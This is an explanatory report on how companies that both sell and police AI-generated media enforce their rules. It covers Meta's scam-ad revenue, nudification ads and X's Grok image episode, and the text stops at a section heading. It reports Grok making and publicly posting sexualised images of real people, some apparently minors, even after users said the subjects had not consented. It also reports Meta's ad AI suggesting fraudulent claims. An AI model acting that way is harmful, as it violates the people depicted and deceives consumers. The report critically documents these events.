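# When one company sells, hosts and polices AI-generated media

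## How one company comes to host, generate and police synthetic media

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that a generative AI model has made or substantially altered. The model learns patterns from a large collection of existing material, then produces new material on request, usually from a typed description. People use these models for advertising, music and satire, and also for fraud, election hoaxes and fake sexual images of real people. Much of the output reaches the public through a few large online services, whose operators decide what may stay up.

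Some companies that host and police synthetic media now also offer the models that generate it. A company has a dual role when it both earns money from synthetic media and enforces rules on it, because some of the posts it judges come from its own product. For *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the policies, help pages and announcements of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. They found stated rules on AI-generated content at 27 of them, and 17 offered users their own AI tools. The survey covers what platforms state, which can differ from what they do. One of the nine authors works at Google, which owns YouTube.

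### Five roles

A company described as a "platform" can hold up to five separate roles, so the word is too vague for judging what the company does. A host runs the service where users post and view content. A trainer uses those uploads to train its own AI models. A seller offers a generator (a model or tool that makes synthetic media), either for a fee or as a free feature that keeps people on the service. An advertising business sells space beside the posts and may share the revenue with the people who made them. An enforcer writes and applies the rules.

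X, formerly Twitter, holds all five. As Hutchinson recounts in *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026), X merged in March 2025 with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot. Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and the combined company took the name SpaceXAI in July. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its 2026 share offering, puts Grok and X in one "AI segment" and lists an image and video generator called Imagine. In it, SpaceX describes X as a "distribution and data engine" for AI and advertises Grok's live access to about 350 million posts a day. Under the prospectus's definition, that count may include AI-generated posts.

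X's terms also cover training, which is separate from live access. ConductAtlas' *License Includes AI and Machine Learning Training* (2026) preserves the clause as it stood on 1 October 2026, under which users license X to train AI models, "generative or another type", on what they provide. *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025), from the Swiss data protection commissioner (FDPIC), adds that users can object to their public posts being used this way. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, SpaceX's filing shows $1.8 billion of advertising sales on X in 2025, about 4.4 million paying subscribers to X and another 1.9 million to Grok.

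Under the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the newest name of the Grok business, logged-in users can choose whether their content trains the company's models. Those terms do not cover Grok inside X, where X's own terms apply. Two people can therefore make the same picture with Grok under different contracts, and anyone checking how the company treats that picture has to find out which contract applies.

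Google, which owns YouTube, both trains and sells the video generator Veo 3. TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* reported in 2025 that Google trains Veo 3 and its Gemini models on YouTube videos, and that creators cannot opt out. Google confirmed the practice but said it uses only a subset of videos, according to Thubron's *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI*. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* describes a setting, off by default, that lets creators allow training by outside companies only.

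Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, acknowledged in September 2024 that it had used public posts to train AI (Fortune, 2024). It also puts generators into its services for users and advertisers. TikTok offers one called AI Alive. Adobe's portfolio site Behance, one of the 40 platforms surveyed by Gao and colleagues, has its own AI tools and rules for their output. OpenAI, by contrast, started as a developer. *Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024) describes its usage rules and its image generator DALL-E, which had guardrails against depicting real people. Deezer, a music streaming service, is at least a host.

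| Company | Host | Trains on uploads | Offers a generator | Earns or pays out advertising money | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | Grok, Imagine | Yes | Yes |
| YouTube | Yes | Yes, through Google (2025) | Veo, through Google | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes (2024) | Meta AI | Yes | Yes |
| TikTok | Yes | ? | AI Alive | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | ? | ? | DALL-E (2024) | ? | Yes, on its own tools |
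| Adobe | Behance | ? | Tools on Behance | ? | Yes, on Behance |
| Deezer | Music | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A question mark means that the role is unconfirmed, not that the company lacks it.

### What an enforcer can do

Removal is the bluntest tool, and it requires a company to set an enforcement threshold, which is how sure it must be that a post breaks a rule before deleting it. Fisher and colleagues found in 2024 that X's policy on manipulated media promised to "err toward removal in borderline cases". Demotion leaves the post up and shows it to fewer people. TikTok, for instance, may keep less serious misinformation out of its personalised For You feed.

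A company can also leave a post alone but stop paying for it. In the 2025 survey, only six of the 27 platforms with stated rules limited earnings from AI-generated content. In the newest case, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced on 4 December that YouTube now excludes fully AI-made tracks from subscription payouts and detects AI imitations of singing voices. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reported the change the same day. A track can lose its payout under this rule even if it hasn't harmed or deceived anyone.

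Labels are far more common. Of the 27 platforms, 18 used them or asked uploaders to disclose AI content. But platforms can find it difficult to know what to label. A platform can ask the uploader, who may lie. It can also read provenance metadata, a record attached to a file that describes how the file was made. Under the main standard, C2PA (also called Content Credentials), the camera or generator writes the record and signs it cryptographically, and the platform checks the signature. A screenshot of the file does not carry the record. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is part of the image, video or sound itself, so it can survive some copying and editing, but only a matching detector can read it. Neither metadata nor watermarks help if the generator's maker does not add them or the platform does not look for them.

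Platforms disagree about what counts as AI-generated content. Gao and colleagues found only nine that define it or a related term. TikTok's definition covers anything that machine learning has generated or modified, while that of Pixiv, a Japanese art site, includes only work in which AI did all or most of the production. A drawing with an AI-retouched background would count on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

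Companies need a different method for known illegal images, especially images of child sexual abuse. Software reduces each upload to a short numerical fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have already identified. Some kinds of hash still match after someone resizes or lightly edits the picture. But this method can't detect newly generated images, because they aren't on the list, and a person with a generator can make as many as they like. For these, companies have to rely on classifiers that estimate what a picture shows, reports from users, and generators that refuse the request.

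### From removal to labels, 2023–2024

Miguel (2023), a researcher at the disinformation research group EU DisinfoLab, compared five large platforms that September and found that only Facebook and TikTok mentioned artificial intelligence in their disinformation rules. Meta's rule banned misleading AI-made videos, but only those that showed a person saying words they had not said. It did not cover a fake photograph or a fake video of someone taking a bribe. Academics criticised the rule, as did the Oversight Board, the panel Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, in a case about an altered video of President Biden.

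Several platforms quickly changed their rules in 2024, an election year (Miguel, 2024). In March YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content, relying largely on their honesty. In April Meta announced that it would label much more AI content and that from July it would stop removing manipulated media unless it broke another rule, such as those on harassment or voter interference. In May TikTok extended its automatic labels to AI content made with other companies' tools. X did not change its rules. Miguel thought Meta's move might be a step backward, since the other rules might not cover every harm.

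The same companies were building generators into their services in these months. Until May 2024, Meta put its "Imagined with AI" label only on photorealistic images from its own Meta AI feature, and TikTok's automatic labels also started with the output of its own tools. This output was easy to label because a company can know what its own generator has made. When Meta gave up removal, it was answering the Oversight Board's recommendations, but it also had a generator to promote, and the timing doesn't show which explains the decision.

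### Whether synthetic media need rules of their own

Fisher and colleagues think special policies of this kind are a mistake. They argue that platforms should improve their general rules and enforce them better. Suppose one person writes a post advising everybody to eat a small rock every day, and another copies the same sentence from a chatbot. If readers don't know where either sentence came from, the posts are equally likely to mislead them, so a platform should treat both the same way. By this standard, the rules of X and TikTok, and Meta's old one, were arbitrary because they treated AI content more harshly than identical content from another source. YouTube did better because it removed misinformation at the same level of risk however it was made.

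Special rules also leave gaps. Meta, X and YouTube all aimed theirs at misleading media, but a fake sexual image can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake. To close all such gaps, a platform would have to duplicate its entire rulebook for AI. A new rule also does little good when the platform fails to enforce an existing one. In January 2024, intimate deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift drew 47 million views. They circulated on X, whose intimate media policy, as worded that May, plainly banned them.

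The argument is hard to rebut for decisions about removal, but it covers less when the host also owns the generator. A rule about posts cannot settle whom the company should pay or whether its tool should have made the image, and Fisher and colleagues accept that developers have their own responsibilities. When one company has both roles, a neutral rule does have the advantage of containing no clause on AI tools that could favour the company's own, though the company could still apply the rule unevenly.

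### Conflict of interest, and what the dual role makes possible

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge a matter on its merits also stands to gain from one outcome. A referee whose brother plays for the home team has a conflict before the match begins, but may still referee it fairly. In the same way, a company's dual role is a reason to check its decisions, but proof of bias has to come from the decisions themselves.

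A host that sells advertising loses views when it removes a popular post, and a company that sells a generator may lose customers if its tool blocks requests that a rival's tool allows. A company that does both has reason to treat the output of its own tools more leniently than the same content from a rival's, a practice called self-preference.

Other interests favour stricter policing, including an easily overlooked one that comes from training AI models. Models can get worse when they are accidentally trained on AI output, so a company that trains on uploads has a reason to identify the synthetic ones. Social Media Today suggests a similar reason for X's efforts to clear out spam and junk posts, since SpaceX is promoting the value of X's data to investors. Still, a company can filter synthetic posts out of its training data and leave them in the feed.

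A company that both generates and hosts media can also do things that a host alone cannot. The most valuable is to block harmful media before it is made. If the company prevents its generator from making a sexual image of a real person, there is no image to find or take down. Of the 17 platforms with their own AI tools, 14 stated in 2025 that they control what the tools produce or how users share it. A company can have this ability and not use it, which is the issue in the dispute over Grok's images on X.

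The operator of a generator can also log each account's requests and the resulting output. SpaceXSI reserves the right to analyse users' content automatically for safety and to have staff review it when they investigate misuse. A host that finds an image made with someone else's tool sees only the account that posted it. The operator of a generator can also read its own watermark, even if it has no detector for anyone else's.

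People still remove the guardrails from openly released models and find ways around those on other models. They can also pass off harmless fiction as news, even if the generator's guardrails worked as intended. The company's extra abilities apply only to its own output, which complicates any test for self-preference. Even a neutral company would catch more of what its own generator made because it can recognise it, so a high number of removals from its own tool does not prove even treatment. A fairer test would compare how the company treats the same content from several tools, after confirming that it could identify each piece.

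## Working out how revenue affects what gets removed

A company that polices posts or ads seldom knows for certain that an item breaks its rules, so it needs an enforcement threshold. Income can raise this threshold without anyone deciding to favour a paying customer. Simple algebra gives an idea of how strong the effect can be, and internal Meta papers allow a comparison with a real company's decisions.

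### A model of the threshold

Let *p* be the chance that an item breaks the rules and *v* the revenue the company earns by leaving it up. If a violating item stays, the company itself bears a cost *c*, which may include fines, lawsuits and departing users. If it removes an item that was in fact allowed, it bears a cost *f*, such as a lost customer or the work of an appeal. In the company's own money, the possible outcomes are:

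| | Item breaks the rules | Item is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | *v* − *c* | *v* |
| Remove it | 0 | −*f* |

On average, leaving the item up earns *v* − *pc*, while removing it loses (1 − *p*)*f*. Removal is the better choice for the company when *pc* − *v* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the company's rule:

remove if *p* > (*v* + *f*) / (*c* + *f*)

Other people also lose when a violating item stays up. Call that harm *h*, and suppose that revenue counts as a benefit to society only when the item is lawful, since nobody wants to credit the takings from a fraud. Leaving the item up is then worth (1 − *p*)*v* − *ph*, and a wrong removal still costs *f*. The best rule for society is:

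remove if *p* > (*v* + *f*) / (*h* + *v* + *f*)

The company's own cost *c* drops out here because a fine only moves money from the company to the state, and *h* already includes the harm that led to the fine.

Here are both rules with made-up numbers:

| Case | *v* | *f* | *c* or *h* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 1 | 1 | *c* = 1.1 | 2 / 2.1 = 95% |
| The company, with 0.1 of generator revenue per item | 1.1 | 1 | *c* = 1.1 | 2.1 / 2.1 = 100% |
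| The company, facing a higher cost | 1 | 1 | *c* = 4 | 2 / 5 = 40% |
| Society | 1 | 1 | *h* = 8 | 2 / 10 = 20% |

In the first case, the company leaves up an ad that is 60% likely to be a fraud, although society would want it removed at 20%. If the company also earns 0.1 per item from the generator that made the ad, the threshold rises to 100%. Since *p* cannot exceed 100%, the company never removes anything, even an item it knows breaks the rules. The extra 0.1 has this large an effect because, when a violation is certain, the company compares only *v* with *c*, and the 0.1 makes them equal.

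Raising *c*, by contrast, lowers the threshold, to 40% at *c* = 4. To bring it down to society's 20%, the company's cost would have to be 9, the sum of the harm and the revenue (*h* + *v*). If fines were the only cost and the regulator caught one violating item in ten, each fine would have to be 90.

These numbers are illustrative. The 1.1 was chosen to produce 95%, a figure that also appears in Meta's papers, so the match is not evidence about Meta. A company with no revenue at stake could also arrive at 95% if it thought a wrong removal was 19 times as bad as a missed violation. A high threshold alone therefore doesn't show whether greed or a fear of punishing innocent people is the reason for it. If the threshold changes when revenue changes and everything else stays the same, that is stronger evidence that revenue affects it.

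*v* includes only the income that the company would lose by removing the item. A subscription to a generator adds a good deal to *v* if the subscriber would cancel over the removed post, and nothing otherwise. The question of what income a removal would lose also arises with X's decision to limit Grok's image tools to paying users, and with YouTube's payments to channels that publish AI slop (low-quality AI content made in bulk to earn views or advertising money).

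### Meta's papers on scam advertising

In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham that drew on internal Meta documents from the previous four years. The pair won an award for the articles, which the Pulitzer Prizes then republished. The articles are the best documentary evidence so far of how a large platform weighs enforcement against revenue.

Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. That December, staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads alone.

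Meta sells its ad space by auction, so when it removes an ad, it can sell the space to the next bidder. It loses the difference between the two prices, which is *v* in the model. Neither figure measures this difference, which may be much smaller than what the scammer paid.

Before each auction, Meta's software estimates how likely it is that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if the software was at least 95% certain. Likely scammers below that level could keep advertising but had to pay more to win, a policy Meta called "penalty bids". This was meant to make scams less profitable and so less common. But the surcharge also raises *v* on every suspect ad that still runs, so the company loses more by removing it.

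Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, the surcharge did not make Meta more money from fraud, but it did let advertisers whom Meta suspected of fraud keep buying ads. Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, a Chinese company among its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more, and told Reuters that it later stopped doing business with it.

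Enforcement staff also had a limit on how much revenue they could lose. A February 2025 document barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year. That was about $135 million of $90 billion, and it also had to cover lawful ads blocked by mistake. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the responsible manager wrote. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads it considered legally riskiest, so the allowance was about 4% of that income. A cap like this can restrict enforcement more than any threshold, because once the allowance is used up, staff must leave up even ads they are sure are fraudulent. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

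Meta staff also compared *v* with *c* directly. In one document, they anticipated fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads. In another, from November 2024, they judged that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. If fines were the only cost, Meta would remove nothing under the model. But Meta removes many ads, so it must expect fraud to have other costs, such as the loss of users and honest advertisers.

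It is harder to establish whether Meta's threshold rose with revenue. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being removed. But big spenders run more ads, so they collect more strikes at the same rate of violation, and wrongly banning one costs Meta more.

An exchange from May 2025 is stronger evidence. Staff had found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in a month. More than three quarters of that spending came under special protections for partner agencies. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, and first checked that colleagues in charge of ad growth wouldn't object. The employees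 had no doubt about the violations and gave revenue as their reason. Stone said that the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

The model leaves out some of what a company controls. It treats *p*, the chance that an item breaks the company's rules, as a given, but the company writes those rules. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The others broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A company also decides how much effort to put into finding violations, and a low removal threshold doesn't help users whose valid reports it ignores or wrongly rejects. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta did this with 96% of roughly 100,000 valid reports a week about scam messages.

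### The China team

Meta's advertising business in China is close to an experiment on how revenue affects what gets removed. Beijing blocks Facebook, but Chinese companies may advertise on it to people abroad. They spent $18.4 billion on Meta's platforms in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of the money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies. When its software flagged an ad from one of them, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay was long enough for scammers to reach a huge audience.

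In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with the problem. In the second half of the year, banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of Chinese revenue. Then, according to a document from late 2024, the company asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By the middle of 2025, banned ads were back to about 16% of Chinese revenue.

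Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it to be disbanded. He said Zuckerberg's instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including China. Meta's systems had also blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before anyone saw them. After publication, he added that Meta had dropped its aim of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of other countries' ads so that it could concentrate on the worst harms worldwide.

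The rise from 9% to 16% seems inconsistent with a redoubled effort in China. Meta was able to halve the problem within months, so a lack of technical means does not explain the earlier level. Why it stopped is less certain, because Reuters could not learn what Zuckerberg had said. Meta's reason for readmitting new agencies, to "unlock" revenue, is better documented. Half of the $240 million a year that these agencies brought in came from ads that broke Meta's safety rules, and Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024.

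### Meta's reply

Meta says the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number but declined to give it. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company put fraud at less than 10% of revenue and gave no other figure. It also complained that the articles focused on its attempts to measure the problem and neglected what it had done about it.

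Stone said Meta made the estimate to check its planned spending on enforcement, and then spent the money. He said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025 by early November, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and the company had substantially expanded the staff working on scam ads despite layoffs. He denied that Meta acts only when regulators force it to, and said users, honest advertisers and Meta itself all want scams gone.

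The same papers support some of this. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives planned to slowly reduce the share of revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods, from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, then to 6% in 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

The removal figures are weaker support. Without knowing how many scam ads got through, we can't tell whether the 134 million Meta removed were most of them or very few. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, as Platformer noted, but it also sells more ads. User reports might have dropped because there were fewer scams or because people stopped bothering to report them. Meta could settle much of this argument by publishing its corrected estimate and the method behind it.

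### Raising the cost in Taiwan

Verifying advertisers' identities before their ads can run makes it harder for banned scammers to return under new names. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of revenue. It adopted what the documents call a "reactive only" stance, accepting universal verification only where lawmakers demanded it. Stone disputed that Meta tries to stall regulation, and said verification is "not a silver bullet".

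In 2024, regulators in Taiwan told Meta that it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to comply. In the model's terms, Taiwan had raised *c* far above *v*, and Meta's behaviour changed as the model predicts.

According to Taiwan's digital ministry, stricter regulation cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating someone by 94% in a year. Based on its own tests, Meta credited verification with an immediate fall in scam ads of up to 29% in the countries that required it. The measures differ, and Taiwan had also built its own AI system to scan ads and a portal where citizens could report them. Taiwan's fines for all of 2025 came to only about $590,000, for four violations.

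The improvement was partly offset in other countries. When Meta's system could not show an ad in Taiwan, it showed the ad more often elsewhere, and Meta recovered much of the revenue. Staff recognised that this would also move the harm to those countries.

Japan's pressure on Meta was easier to satisfy. Officials searched the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads, to see how many scams they could find. Meta staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious ads they found, until they had gone four days without finding any. Japan did not impose the verification rules that Meta feared, and Meta went on to use the method in other countries. Stone said there is nothing misleading about this, since an ad removed from the library also disappears from the platform. That is fair for the deleted ads, but if a company cleans up exactly the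 searches that a regulator runs, the regulator's sample no longer represents the rest of the ads on the platform.

### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

Lawsuits against Meta soon followed the Reuters series. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, the Consumer Federation of America in April 2026, and Santa Clara County, California, in May. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a press release on the site of a law firm working for the county, describes the county's case from the plaintiff's side. The county alleges that Meta's "revenue guardrails" limited enforcement and that the company's AI tools helped create and refine scam ads.

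The allegation about AI tools may matter legally. Law professor Eric Goldman told the Miami Herald that Meta may invoke Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. That protection is weaker when a service helped make the material, so a company that supplies the generator may lose some of the protection it has as a host.

On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over the scam ads. It wants civil penalties, refunds for consumers, the return of Meta's profits and a court-appointed monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Stone called the suit "unfounded" in a statement to Horwitz and Paul (2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). He said the attorney general had refused to discuss Meta's protections, and he pointed to the removal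 of 159 million scam ads in a year and wider use of advertiser verification.

No court has yet upheld these allegations, and Meta has done well in some related cases. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams that Meta's AI tools had allegedly enabled (Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). He found that federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state claims, so the ruling did not settle what the tools did. In a suit by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated, a judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

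Regulators have had more effect on Meta's practice. In August the company introduced ad verification in Poland after a request for a €250 million fine and pressure from business, according to iMagazine's *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot* (2026). On 3 December the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission thinks that Meta did neither properly for scam ads, and that the risk remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. It suggested advertiser verification among other remedies.

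Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover. That would be about $12 billion on 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, far more than the $1 billion Meta's staff once expected. Spread over the four years of reports, the maximum would be $3 billion a year. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from higher-risk scam ads, but that figure is worldwide, and the fine would concern only the EU.

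### How far the scam-ad evidence carries over

All of this evidence is about ads, and only some of them contained synthetic media. The $16 billion includes plenty of fraud that needs no AI, such as fake shops and unlicensed casinos, so it can't be used as a figure for Meta's income from deepfakes. But fake celebrity endorsements made with AI were among the ads that upset Japan's regulators, and the European Commission cites AI-generated impersonations of public figures as a tactic that Meta failed to assess.

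Ads are also a special case for the model because an advertiser pays the platform directly, so *v* is easy to see and can be large. An ordinary post earns money through the ads shown near it, and a viewer who loses one video will probably watch another, so revenue should have less influence on whether any single post is removed. On other platforms, the evidence to look for is a practice such as a budget for lost revenue or softer treatment of big customers, not the 95% figure.

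In November 2025, Horwitz bought ads that promised a 10% weekly return, to see whether Meta would stop them. Meta's own AI feature, Advantage+, proposed ten alternatives, some with AI-generated people, and suggested text about a "proven system" for a steady weekly income. Horwitz declined the suggestions because they made false claims. His original ads ran and reached more than 20,000 people. Meta had offered to make synthetic media for a scam, sold the ad space and was responsible for stopping the scam. This was only one test, but the checks on Meta's generator failed to catch content that its ad rules prohibit.

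### Ads for nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to make sexualised or nude images of real people without their consent. Meta bans ads for these apps, yet researchers keep finding such ads on its platforms. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that many of the ads he counted up to early September came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect.

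In July the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit, counted roughly 7,600 AI nudify ads on Meta that had come through one Beijing agency, GatherOne. GatherOne is one of Meta's approved partners, according to The News International's *Meta ran 7,600 China-linked AI nudify ads, report says* (2026). Seven months earlier, Reuters had named the agency as the source of one of the accounts in Horwitz's test.

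A letter to Zuckerberg dated 18 November, published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), gives a far larger count. It cites the research group AI Forensics, which linked 444 connected apps to more than 84,000 ads since January. Some of the apps hid their sexual functions from people who opened them directly but showed them to people who came from a Facebook or Instagram ad. The letter also cites the Tech Transparency Project, which in September identified 332 paid ads with apparent child sexual abuse material. Of these, 298 led to apps that generate images or video.

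These counts may overlap, so they can't be added together. According to AdNews' *Ads for child sexual exploitation reportedly ran across Instagram and Facebook* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project found GatherOne's ads in Meta's Ad Library. A search there can miss ads that Meta has already deleted.

The number of ads can't tell us how much Meta earned from them either, because advertisers spend very different sums on each. But suppose that each of the 84,000 ads brought in $1,000, which is probably generous for small apps. The total would be $84 million, or about 0.04% of Meta's annual revenue. That is very little for Meta, and the harm to the people in the pictures is severe, so a wish to keep this income is a poor explanation for the ads. More plausibly, they benefit from arrangements that protect much larger revenue, such as the delayed removal of ads from partner agencies.

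In June 2025 Meta announced new detection measures, steps against networks of advertisers and legal action against the operator of the app CrushAI. It also shares the web addresses of such services with other companies through an industry programme called Lantern. Cindy Southworth, who leads Meta's policy on women's safety, said in July 2026 that the company acts firmly against these apps and that advertisers who break its rules can face financial penalties and account closure (Сизов, 2026, *Instagram та Facebook запускали рекламу зі штучним інтелектом*).

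Meta also says that the advertisers evade detection with harmless-looking text, replacement web domains and networks of related accounts. This is a good defence when an app conceals what it does, but not when a known offender returns under similar details. An outsider could test how much the partner arrangements contribute by placing the same prohibited but harmless ad through a protected agency account and an ordinary one, then timing how long each stays up. Horwitz ran a limited version of this test in 2025. Meta's systems quickly shut down a flagged ad from an ordinary account, while his ads on agency accounts kept running.

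## Checking who controls the generator: Grok on X

The scam ads on Meta came from outside advertisers. On X, in the winter of 2025–26, the company's own chatbot, Grok, made sexualised pictures of real people and posted them from its own account. X knew which tool had made the pictures without needing a watermark or a detector. It could also have stopped Grok from making them, which a host without its own generator cannot do. There is good evidence of what the company did, but much less evidence of its reasons.

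### Who owned the generator and the host

Musk's AI company, xAI, already owned X when the trouble began, but SpaceX bought xAI afterwards. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of its prospectus, describes both mergers as deals between "entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both sides each time. He was due to hold about 82% of SpaceX's votes after the share sale. The AI business was still called xAI during the episode. Musk announced its current name, SpaceXSI, in October, as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

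Musk therefore had the power to change the generator, the host and the rules of both, but this doesn't show that he or anyone else chose to allow the pictures.

### From launch to the January limits

Grok was altering photos of real women well before December. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that X users pointed this out in 2025 and that one post in June drew more than 27 million views.

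xAI built its editing tools into X on 29 December, according to The Independent. Anyone with an account could now ask Grok to change a photo, including one of somebody else, and Grok's account posted the result in public. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

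Many of the images showed women in revealing clothes or sexual poses, and some appeared to show children. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Grok typically refused to make nude images but would show people from photographs in revealing clothes.

X first limited image creation to paying users, on 8 January according to the New York Times and on 9 January according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The number of images fell significantly, but subscribers could still create them. On 14 January, X stopped Grok's account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, this block applied worldwide, while a second block, on generating new images of the same kind, applied only where such images are illegal.

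Neither step closed all the ways of reaching Grok, which also has its own app and website:

| From | Grok's account on X | Grok's app and website |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December | Open to anyone with an account | Open |
| 8–9 January | Paying users only | Website still open for free |
| 14 January | No edits showing real people in revealing clothing | Sexual images still possible in private |

The entry for the free website comes from Futurism, and the one for private images comes from Conger and colleagues. X had announced that xAI would also restrict the app in places where such images are illegal, but the Washington Post found that US users could still make them in the app.

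The block on X was also incomplete. Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that revealing fakes were still fairly easy to get with a free account on 15 January. In February, Reuters reported that Grok was making sexualised images of people even when users warned it that those people had not consented. In April, NBC News found that Grok was still generating sexualised images in public, including of actors and pop stars. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026) reports both findings and concludes that the curbs seem to have slowed the abuse but not stopped it.

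Apple and Google could have applied outside pressure because their app stores distribute Grok. Both stores prohibit apps of this kind and had removed similar ones from other developers. Neither had removed Grok by late January, according to Engadget.

### Where xAI could have intervened

Both the user and the developer shape a picture made with Grok. In an opinion piece, *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, the AI researcher Salvaggio (2026) lists the points at which a developer can change the result. The developer chooses the training data and writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every request. It can also rewrite a request before the model acts on it, or check the finished picture with image-recognition software and withhold it. On X, the company also decided that the picture would go straight into a public feed, which most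 image tools don't do.

xAI had published Grok's system prompt, so outsiders could read what it said. One line told Grok that certain words for young people do not necessarily mean that a person is under age. Salvaggio thinks this could make the model less likely to apply its own warnings about child abuse material. That is plausible, but it would take a test with and without the line to show how much difference it made.

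How X treated finished pictures is better evidence. X was already marking some of Grok's images as unsuitable for work and hiding them until a viewer clicked. So it had software that recognised at least some sexual images, and used it to add a warning when it could have blocked the post. Such software makes mistakes, and X allows adult content, so blocking everything it flagged would also have removed lawful pictures. But X could have blocked only flagged edits of uploaded photos, where the risk to a real person is greatest, which is roughly what the January block did.

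### Two counts of the images

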